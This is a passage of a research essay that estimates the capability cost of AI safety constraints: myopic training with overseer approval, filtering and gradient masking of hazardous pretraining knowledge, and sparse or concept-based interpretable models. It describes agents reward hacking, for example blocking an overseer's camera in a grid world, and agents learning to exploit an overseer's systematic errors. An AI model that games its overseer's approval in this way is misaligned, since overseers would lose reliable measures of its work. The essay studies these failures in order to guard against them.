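| 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 99 |

At full myopia, the bound rules out almost no loss, and it's easy to invent a task where the loss comes close to the bound. For example, one action could give a reward of 1 and end the task, while another gives 0.99 now and 1 at every later step. The myopic agent takes the first action and gets 1 instead of 99.99.

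On other tasks, myopia doesn't reduce performance, however long the tasks last. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) gives the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions don't affect the outcomes of later ones. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and the environment that limit the loss in intermediate cases. The loss therefore depends less on the number of steps than on how far an action's effects reach.

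A short horizon can even help an agent that has little data. Jiang and colleagues simulated small random tasks in which the agent estimated the effects of its actions from limited experience. Planning with a discount well below 0.99 gave the best results on average, because a short-sighted planner has fewer policies to choose from and is less likely to overfit. The best discount rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar pattern in a theoretical bound on the loss, which was lowest with full myopia below 50,000 samples and with the full horizon above 900,000. This benefit is therefore unlikely to offset the capability lost to myopia when a developer has plenty of data.

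### What approval changes

Approval gives a myopic agent some foresight. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent would collect by taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Suppose the overseer's estimate of Q is never off by more than e, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

If a is the best action and the agent takes b instead, the overseer must have scored b at least as high as a. At worst, the overseer scored a too low by e and b too high by e, so

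Q(s, b) ≥ Q(s, a) − 2e

Each choice lowers the best total the agent can still reach by at most 2e, so the agent loses at most 2eT over T steps. With e = 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.2 over ten steps and 2 over a hundred. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves the corresponding bound for discounted rewards, 2e/(1 − γ), which is also 2 with the same e and γ = 0.99.

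Whether a loss of 2 is serious depends on how the task is rewarded. If each of a hundred steps can add up to 1 to the total reward, the loss is 2% of the maximum, which is much better than losing 99%. But if the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the bound on the loss reaches 1 after fifty steps and guarantees nothing beyond that.

An error of 0.01 is also hard to achieve on a long task. When the total is near 100, the overseer has to be accurate to within 0.01%. An overseer who is off by 1% of that total has an e of 1, and the bound becomes 200, which is more than the agent could earn.

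Developers have some control over T, because they decide what counts as a step. Grouping a hundred small steps into ten large ones cuts the bound by a factor of ten if e stays the same. But e would probably rise, since a larger step is harder to judge and leaves more room for a hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous within it. They think this could be a severe restriction for strongly superhuman agents.

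### When errors cancel and when they compound

The 2eT bound is a worst case. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on agents that plan with a learned model of the world, includes a one-step task that reaches it. With e = 0.01, one action is worth 0.02 and another is worth 0. The overseer values both at 0.01, and the agent breaks the tie by choosing the action worth 0, so it loses 0.02.

Most errors do less damage than the worst case. If the overseer overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the agent loses nothing. Random errors often leave the ranking unchanged too. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.01 more, and the overseer's error on each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. The agent then picks the worse action one time in eight, for an average loss of 0.00125 per step. Over a hundred steps, the loss averages about 0.13, compared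 with a worst case of 2.

Training tends to push the agent toward the worst case. An agent with thousands of possible actions will often find one that the overseer overrates by nearly the full e. If the overseer makes the same mistake every time, the agent will learn to rely on it. A more capable agent may therefore come closer to the worst case than a weaker one with the same overseer.

Errors can also compound inside the overseer's own forecast. To judge an early step, the overseer has to picture everything that follows, and one wrong turn spoils the rest. *Dual-Frontier* shows that if a model of the world mispredicts each transition with probability p, its estimate of the total reward over H steps can be wrong by about

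p · R · H(H − 1)/2

Choosing between two plans using such estimates can lose twice as much reward. With p = 0.001 and R = 1, the largest loss rises from 0.09 over ten steps (0.9% of the total reward) to 9.9 over a hundred (9.9%). So the fraction of reward lost to myopia, and not only the amount, could grow with task length unless the overseer gets better at forecasting.

### Looking a few steps ahead

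A developer can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues describe M-step myopia, in which the agent optimises its rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval of where it ends up. Unlike a discount, this gives rewards beyond the cutoff no direct influence on the agent's present choice. They still have some indirect influence, because they shape how the agent will act at its next few steps, and those actions affect what it chooses now.

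A longer horizon usually improves performance, but it can also reduce it. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they can't prove that each extra step of foresight raises the reward, or that a short horizon rules out every multi-step reward hack.

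They tested the compromise in the grid world with the camera, varying the horizon from one step to the full fifty. To imitate an imperfect overseer, they added random noise to the approval. With perfect approval, a horizon of one was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, a range of horizons gave good performance without hacking.

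It is unclear whether that range still exists on longer tasks. When a bigger grid lengthened both the intended solution and the hack, the pattern stayed much the same. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. This is encouraging for tasks where cheating takes more steps than honest work, but much less so for a hundred-step task that contains a five-step hack. Developers usually won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

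Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. But it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad overseer can be worse for safety than none.

Results from simulated robots are less encouraging about how short the horizon can be. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, trained agents to optimise the next k steps with the help of an estimate of long-term value. They prove that the loss is at most proportional to

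e · γ^k / (1 − γ^k)

With γ = 0.99, this expression is 99e for one step, 9.5e for ten and 1.5e for fifty, so looking ten steps ahead instead of one removes about 90% of the possible loss. But in the paper's four tests with continuous movement, the agents needed a k of around 20% to 30% of the full task to do well. One-step agents learned very little in those tests, though they did well on average on Mountain Car, a simpler problem. If that 20% to 30% held for a hundred-step office task, the agent would need a horizon of 20 or 30 steps, which is easily long enough for a hack. A better overseer might allow a much shorter horizon, because the value estimates in these tests came only from recorded demonstrations and were crude.

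### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose value the overseer can't see |
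| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Recreates ordinary training |

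Most of MONA's main experiments used the second method. Long tasks will tempt developers to choose methods further down the list, because predictions get harder as tasks get longer, while running a task to the end still produces a score. The loss of capability might then stay small, but mainly because the developer had given up much of the protection.

In a first attempt, Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One predicts the chance of the intended behaviour and the other predicts the chance of a hack. The approval is the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

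Most of that gap may be unrelated to the overseer. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million, roughly 650 times as long. Most of the pilot's settings also had only one random seed. The absence of hacking is weak evidence too, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath points out both problems and suggests longer runs, which could either improve performance or bring back hacking. A fair test of the learned overseer would also train an agent with perfect approval for the same number of steps.

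### Step-by-step feedback in language models

Research on mathematical reasoning offers some evidence about longer chains of steps. It compares outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, with process supervision, which checks each step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, came close to measuring how much a one-step horizon reduces capability. They tested a model with 70 billion weights on grade-school maths problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 sample solutions, and a reward model trained on these marks judged whether the steps so far were correct. In the process version of training, the program treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 versions of the step, the program kept the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there. In the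 outcome version, the program chose among 96 complete solutions, using a reward model trained on final answers.

The process-trained model got 12.9% of the final answers wrong and the outcome-trained model 12.7%. The difference is about three of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. Their reasoning was also about equally good. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.8% of the process-trained model's contained a faulty step, compared with 3.4% of the outcome-trained model's.

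The shorter horizon barely reduced performance here, but the conditions were favourable. The program stopped solutions at 15 steps, and annotators could see a correct solution while they judged. The process reward model also started from the weights of the outcome reward model, so it had already learned from final answers. MONA's approval can't depend on outcomes, so a strict test of it would need a process reward model that didn't start from those weights.

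Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and a model based on GPT-4. They collected 800,000 human judgements on individual steps, trained a reward model on them, and used it to pick the best of many sample solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two reward models had different training data, but the one trained on steps also did better in a smaller comparison where both were trained on the same solutions.

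This is good evidence that judging individual steps can produce a better reward model. It doesn't directly measure myopia, because Lightman and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Their reward model also scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so long solutions can score low even when each step is very likely correct. With a probability of 0.99 per step, a ten-step solution scores 0.90 and a hundred-step solution scores 0.37.

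Human judgements are expensive, so later methods use cheaper substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, rates a step by having the model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers can't directly check whether an agent's action was correct, as they often can in mathematics, so they have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. This kind of feedback may preserve capability on long tasks, but it depends on outcomes, so MONA can't use it.

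Formal checks avoid that problem. *LeanPRM* gets its step labels from Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each step of a program against a declared specification. These methods don't need an outcome or a human judge. However, a valid step may not help complete the task, so an agent on a long task would also need someone to judge whether the step was useful.

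### An experiment on horizon and model size

A direct test would vary the horizon, task length and model size together. The number of steps is a poor measure of length, since a thousand independent steps need no foresight. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes a better measure, the effective planning window, which is the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead for all its choices to be optimal. Researchers could build families of tasks with windows of 2, 5, 20 and 100 steps and train agents on each with horizons of 1, 5, 20 and the full task.

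Some tasks should contain a hack and some should not, because the loss of capability can be measured on its own only in tasks without one. A few should also contain an excellent strategy that the overseer underrates. The researchers would need to know the true reward in every task and measure the overseer's error separately at each task length. They should give every agent, including the baseline, the same reinforcement-learning compute. Ordinary training also works less well when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the gap between myopic and ordinary agents on long tasks may be smaller than is possible in theory.

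With four model sizes and three random seeds, this design requires 192 training runs for each type of task, so most of the models would have to be small. The most useful result would be how fast the loss grows with the planning window. If a window ten times longer makes the loss about ten times larger, the overseer's errors are simply adding up. A hundredfold increase in the loss would suggest that the errors compound, and almost no increase would mean that they mostly cancel.

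Repeating the comparison at each model size would show whether larger agents benefit more from the same approval or only become better at finding its mistakes. The researchers should run it both with a fixed overseer and with one that grows along with the agent. Otherwise they could blame the short horizon for a loss of capability caused by inadequate oversight.

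## What does it cost to restrict what a model learns, and where it stores it?

Unlike myopic training, restrictions on data and gradients can apply from the start of pretraining, so researchers have estimated compute multipliers for them. The developer picks a subject that the model should not know, such as how to make biological weapons. The model's loss on text about that subject is the forget loss, which the constraint is meant to raise. Its loss on all other text is the retain loss, and any increase in it is the safety tax. The constraint should therefore produce a large compute multiplier on the removed subject and as small a one as possible on everything else.

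### Filtering documents and tokens

To filter documents, a developer labels a sample of them, trains a small classifier on the labels, runs it over the whole training corpus, and discards every document that scores above a threshold. Token filtering applies the same procedure to individual tokens. If a cookery article mentions salmonella, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the words about the infection.

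Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filtering. They filtered medical content as a stand-in for dangerous skills, because their models were too small to show a clear result on those skills. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, removing tokens meant that learning medicine took about 7,000 times as much compute, compared with about 30 times for filtering documents. In compute-optimal training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the token-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights, and the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million.

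The loss in capabilities that the filtering was meant to preserve was much smaller. On multiple-choice exams, the 1.8-billion-weight token-filtered models did slightly worse than the baseline in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford show the retain loss at each model size, from 61 million weights up, only as curves, and they give multipliers only for medicine. Exam scores can't replace the missing multipliers, because a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.2 on biology might barely change the scores.

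Token filtering also gave a better trade-off than document filtering. In the 521-million-weight models, it did less damage to biology ability for the same damage to medical ability. Document filtering discards a lot of harmless text and still misses some medical text. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents contained a few medical tokens, and only 23% contained none.

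A developer can't save much by filtering only the later part of training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective.

### Filtering a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their full filter first uses a word list to pick out documents with at least two suspicious terms, then runs a classifier on only those documents. Because the word list cleared 91.6% of the documents, the classifier needed 0.83% as much compute as training the model. On its own, that overhead multiplies training compute by about 1.008.

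The loss of data was larger. For the main pretraining text, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents. For the smaller dataset used at the end of training, the word list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. The classifier is imprecise too. Shilov and colleagues report that when it catches 98% of the target documents, only 44% of those it flags are real targets.

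O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining text, so the filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the baseline, 550 billion. They found no decline on exam questions outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading. But they report benchmark scores at only one model size and give no compute multiplier, and such tests could easily miss a small slowdown.

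The filter gave strong protection. The models still resisted relearning the removed material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it. However, they could use dangerous information in the prompt.

### Masking gradients

A developer can keep text on an unwanted subject in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that can be deleted. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea, called gradient routing, in 2024. Shilov and colleagues improved it with a method called selective gradient masking.

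They tested the method by removing biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved a small share of the network for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. Training then depends on the label of the text:

- Text labelled as biology passes through the whole network, but the program sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
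- Text that is confidently not biology passes through with the reserved weights switched off, so the ordinary weights learn to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

Suppose a biology article produces a gradient of 0.3 for an ordinary weight and 0.5 for a reserved one. The program replaces the 0.3 with 0 and keeps the 0.5, so the article changes only the reserved weight. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

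Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two document filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each method, they report the percentage less compute that the baseline would need to reach the same loss. If the baseline would need 38% less, the method needs 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6, times as much compute as the baseline. The table converts all their figures to this multiplier.

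| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 | about 100 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 1.08 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Culture, geography, history | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

Masking removed the most biology and slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% (the paper also gives 6%). The filters have multipliers below 1 on general knowledge because all runs used the same compute, so the filtered runs spent more of it on the remaining articles. A developer who chose masking over the weak filter would therefore need about 16% more compute to reach the same general knowledge.

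Small differences in this table deserve some caution. Biology made up only 3.7% of the tokens, so replacing it with other articles can't easily explain a 10% gain. The multipliers also rely on scaling laws that Shilov and colleagues fitted to just four model sizes.

The 2024 version of gradient routing was far less efficient. Its final loss was about the same as the weak-filter model's after 20% of training, which implies that it needed about 5 times as much training as the filter. The true multiple is probably higher, because a weak-filter run planned to stop at 20% would have lowered its learning rate by then and reached a better loss. The older method blocks the error signal as it passes back through the network, which also disturbs the updates to other weights. Selective masking calculates every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. Most of the older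 method's inefficiency therefore came from its implementation rather than from confining knowledge.

### When labels are missing

The main reason to accept the extra cost of masking is that labels are never complete. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in full. With masking, an unlabelled biology article still mostly changes the weights reserved for biology, because they already specialise in the subject and so receive larger gradients from it.

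Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100%, by definition, for a filter. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, and in the largest it stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. But the tax was higher than on Wikipedia. The masked model finished training with English only as good as a model with a 99% accurate filter had reached after 80% of its training, a multiplier of at least 1.25.

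In a larger test, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*) gave the network a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, and updates the shared weights with a probability the developer chooses.

That probability sets the strength of the constraint. Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 on a small model trained on children's stories. The multiplier fell from 1.11 to 1.03 on general stories, but it also fell from 1.45 to 1.12 on the removed topics. Sharing more knowledge improves the whole model, including on the topics it is supposed to lose.

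They then hid half of the labels from models with 400 million weights. On the removed subjects, the modular model had a multiplier of 1.67, compared with 1.18 for filtering. On general text, the multipliers were 1.04 and 1.01. When many labels are missing, the modular model therefore removes the subjects much more thoroughly than filtering does, but needs about 3% more compute.

In the same experiment, a filter with perfect labels had a multiplier of 1.09 on general text, which is harder to explain because the four subjects made up only 1% of the data. Roland and colleagues suggest that text on these subjects helps the model learn other things. Yet in their 800-million-weight models, the average multiplier for filtering was only 1.01. Most of those models kept one of the four subjects, which may account for part of the difference. Estimates of a tax below 10% depend a lot on the details of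 the experiment.

Roland and colleagues also tested models from 50 million to 5 billion weights that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. Performance on general text stayed close to the baseline at every size, while the slowdown on the removed subjects grew with model size. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. Those experiments add removable parts to a frozen, pretrained model, so they don't show how much capability a model loses when routing is used during pretraining.

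#### Serving trusted users

A developer may want to give vetted virologists a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each version, so five versions take five times the compute of one. Roland and colleagues produced all five from a single run by switching modules on or off.

Selective masking also gives two versions of the model, but the one that keeps the subject may be poor at it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model's multiplier on biology was already 6.7 before the reserved weights were deleted. A looser setting reduced this to 1.4 but made the removal less thorough, so the multiplier after deletion was about 8 instead of 100. Under the stricter setting, vetted biologists would therefore bear much of the capability loss, even though the constraint isn't aimed at them.

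### Why the cost concentrates near the boundary

The strict filter on Wikipedia appeared to improve the model's general knowledge, but it tripled the compute needed to reach the same loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because it was designed to remove those articles too. A filter aimed only at the hazard also does most of its damage in related subjects, partly because its mistakes are concentrated there. A classifier for dangerous virology is much more likely to flag an article about vaccines than one about medieval farming.

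Suppose the hazardous subject makes up 1% of the training text and a closely related field makes up 4%. A filter that catches 98% of the hazardous text with a precision of 44% flags 0.98/0.44, or about 2.2% of all text. This includes harmless text equal to about 1.25% of all text. If these mistakes are spread evenly, only 1.3% of the harmless text is lost, but if they all fall in the related field, that field loses 31% of its text.

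Better classifiers would reduce these mistakes but not the rest of the capability loss, because learning one subject also helps a model learn others. The weak Wikipedia filter targeted only biology, yet its multiplier on neighbouring subjects was 1.08. Token filtering can keep the harmless parts of a mixed document, but it can't separate facts that belong to both a harmful subject and a harmless one. For example, how a virus enters a cell matters for designing both vaccines and weapons.

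An average over all text therefore understates the capability loss for the people most affected. Subjects closely related to a hazard are often valuable, such as vaccine research, which is related to biological weapons, and network defence, which is related to hacking. Researchers should report a separate multiplier for each of these subjects.

### From medicine to real hazards

Medicine is a much larger target than most real hazards. Whether removing a smaller target would reduce capability less depends on how often the filter flags harmless text by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless text and catches 98% of the target. About 96% of the text it removes is target text if the target makes up 18% of the corpus, but only 9% is if the target makes up 0.1%. The model loses about 1% of its harmless text either way, so this part of the capability loss is no smaller for a rarer hazard.

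The boundary is also easier to choose for a harmless stand-in than for a real hazard. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medicine but left out epidemiology and psychiatry, and that choice posed no safety risk. With a real hazard, moving the boundary can leave dangerous knowledge in the model or remove useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

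Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training a frontier model has no such model to use. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A developer could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but in the experiments this also raised the loss on other subjects.

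Developers want to remove some behaviours as well as subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The multipliers for medicine and biology are therefore a poor guide to the cost of removing, for example, a tendency to deceive.

Researchers can measure how much harmless capability is lost by filtering out the real hazardous material, rather than a stand-in, and testing the model on neighbouring subjects. This works even if the model is too small to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues did part of this by testing school and college biology separately. But they left out virology and medical genetics, where the loss is likely to be largest, because both overlap heavily with the hazardous material.

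## What does it cost to keep a model's internals or reasoning readable?

Three other constraints are meant to let people see how a model reaches its answers, whereas removing a subject leaves the rest of the model as hard to inspect as before. Developers can force most of the model's weights to zero, route its predictions through labelled concepts, or have it reason in ordinary text. Estimates of the penalty range from a slight rise in loss to a thousandfold increase in compute.

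### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary "dense" network, each unit connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things, so it is very hard to trace how the network produced a particular word. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train networks whose units have only a few connections each.

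The researchers trained small language models on Python code. After every update, the training program kept the weights in each matrix that were largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if it could keep half of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, it would set the last two to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it larger than one of the weights that had been kept. The program started with all the weights in use and kept fewer of them over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

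To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. They required this part, which they call a circuit, to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They count a model as more readable if its circuits contain fewer connections on average.

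Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing quotation marks needed only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to where the closing mark belongs.

This readability had some practical use. Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

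If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. Training on more text also lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues still found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

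#### Why sparse models need so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as dense models of similar capability. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because chips normally multiply by a sparse model's zero weights too. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its specialised matrix units, which need solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the general-purpose units that can skip zeros.

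Skipping zeros should therefore save time once fewer than about one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it helped only below one in 100. At one in 1,000, it could in theory make a multiplication up to 60 times faster. But each training step needs three large multiplications of about equal size, and skipping zeros can't speed up the one that calculates the weights' gradients, because both of its matrices are dense. Even if the other two took no time, training would be only three times faster. The researchers think an approximation might get around this. They also attribute part of the inefficiency to units that stop working during training, which better methods could prevent.

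They are much less hopeful about closing the whole gap. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to move each one separately, so it could never be as efficient as a chip that works on dense blocks. They conclude that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Researchers have little reason to exaggerate the inefficiency of their own method, so this judgement is somewhat credible, although the range of 100 to 1,000 is clearly rough.

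Their more modest goal is to build a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, which could teach researchers what to look for in dense models. If the same range held at that size, the largest would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations to train, compared with about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3.

#### Are the circuits real?

A small circuit is useful for safety only if it reflects what the model does. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit ruins the model's performance on the task. They concede that freezing the parts outside the circuit at their average values is a fairly weak test, and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program later replicated their main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations (*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*).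 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research. The compute multiplier for a model that people can read correctly may therefore be higher still.

Some researchers avoid most of the cost by starting from a finished dense model. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) removes only connections between tokens, after ordinary training, and reports circuits with up to 100 times fewer connections. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a dense model's weights into simpler pieces. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between them at each layer. By changing one unit in the sparse model, they could change the dense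 model's choice of quotation mark. This lets a developer keep the efficient dense model, but people then study the sparse model in its place.

### Passing predictions through concepts

Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable AI, applies its constraint at only one point in the network. A language model's layers produce a list of numbers h, and a final layer converts h into a score for every possible next token. The company inserts a "concept module" between the two, which rewrites h as a sum:

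h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of labelled concepts, such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine, u is the contribution of concepts the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. There are 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 discovered ones, but in the finished model at most 160 contribute to any one prediction. Training rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts and penalises a large remainder.

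The final layer adds up these contributions. If k adds 2.0 to a token's score, u adds 1.5 and ε adds 0.5, the score is 4.0 and the concepts (k and u) account for 87.5% of it. Their share averages 87.6% in Steerling-8B, the company's model with 8 billion weights.

#### The "constant gap"

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares standard models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens a block at a time, each with and without the module. The company trained several sizes of each of the four families at four compute budgets, found the lowest loss at each budget, and fitted a line through the results. It reports that the module leaves the slope of the line unchanged and adds a small constant gap. An earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, called this a "fixed tax".

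Guide Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, the company's co-founder and chief executive, Adebayo (2026), presents Steerling-8B as a demonstration of its approach.

The gap is constant on a graph with logarithmic axes for both loss and compute, which means that the module raises total loss by a fixed percentage. This is equivalent to a fixed compute multiplier. Guide Labs plots the gap but doesn't state its size, and "small" could describe a wide range of multipliers. For standard models without the module, loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.060), where C is compute. If the module raised total loss by 1%, the multiplier would be 1.01^(1/0.060), or about 1.18. It would be about 1.39 for a 2% rise and 2.26 for a 5% rise.

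The slopes also differ more than the company's summary suggests.

| Type of model | Exponent without the module | Exponent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The 90% confidence intervals don't overlap in either row. According to these fits, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by about 2% of the loss for standard models and about 4% for diffusion models.

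Guide Labs has a plausible explanation. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the module holds 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only about 4% of those in Steerling-8B. This handicaps the small models and makes the line look steeper than it should. But the same handicap would also distort the gap, so these experiments can't show that the true gap is constant.

The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the company's summary. The budgets ranged from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations without the module and from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 with it, so they overlap across only a factor of ten. Every run used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some families better than others.

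Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the comparison, but Guide Labs trained no matching model without the module. It used the smaller models to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That error of about 4%, compared with under 1% for VaultGemma, could easily hide a gap of 1% or 2%.

#### Comparison with other companies' models

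Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with other companies' models on seven benchmarks. Steerling-8B averages 51.6%, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2% and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3%, which each used about twice as much compute.

The lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, on which Steerling-8B scores 44.4% and the other two models score 13.1% and 17.4%. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% before a final stage of training that included much more maths. On the other six tests, it averages 52.9%, behind LLaMA2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%. LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that used about twice the compute, averages 61.8% across all seven tests.

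None of these models is a matched baseline. Guide Labs also mistakenly hid too many tokens for much of the training, which lowered some scores for reasons unrelated to concepts. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how much the module reduces capability, if at all.

#### What the remainder hides

The small gap depends heavily on the remainder ε. With ε included, the three parts add up to exactly the original h, so the final layer can receive everything it would in an ordinary model. Guide Labs removed ε from a model with 1.5 billion weights, which forced every prediction to go through the concepts, and the loss was much higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a four-choice test, the model levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% when it kept the remainder. Guessing scores 25%, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

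A critic in the forum post *Steerling-8B* doubts that the concepts explain the model at all. Training the module to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions.

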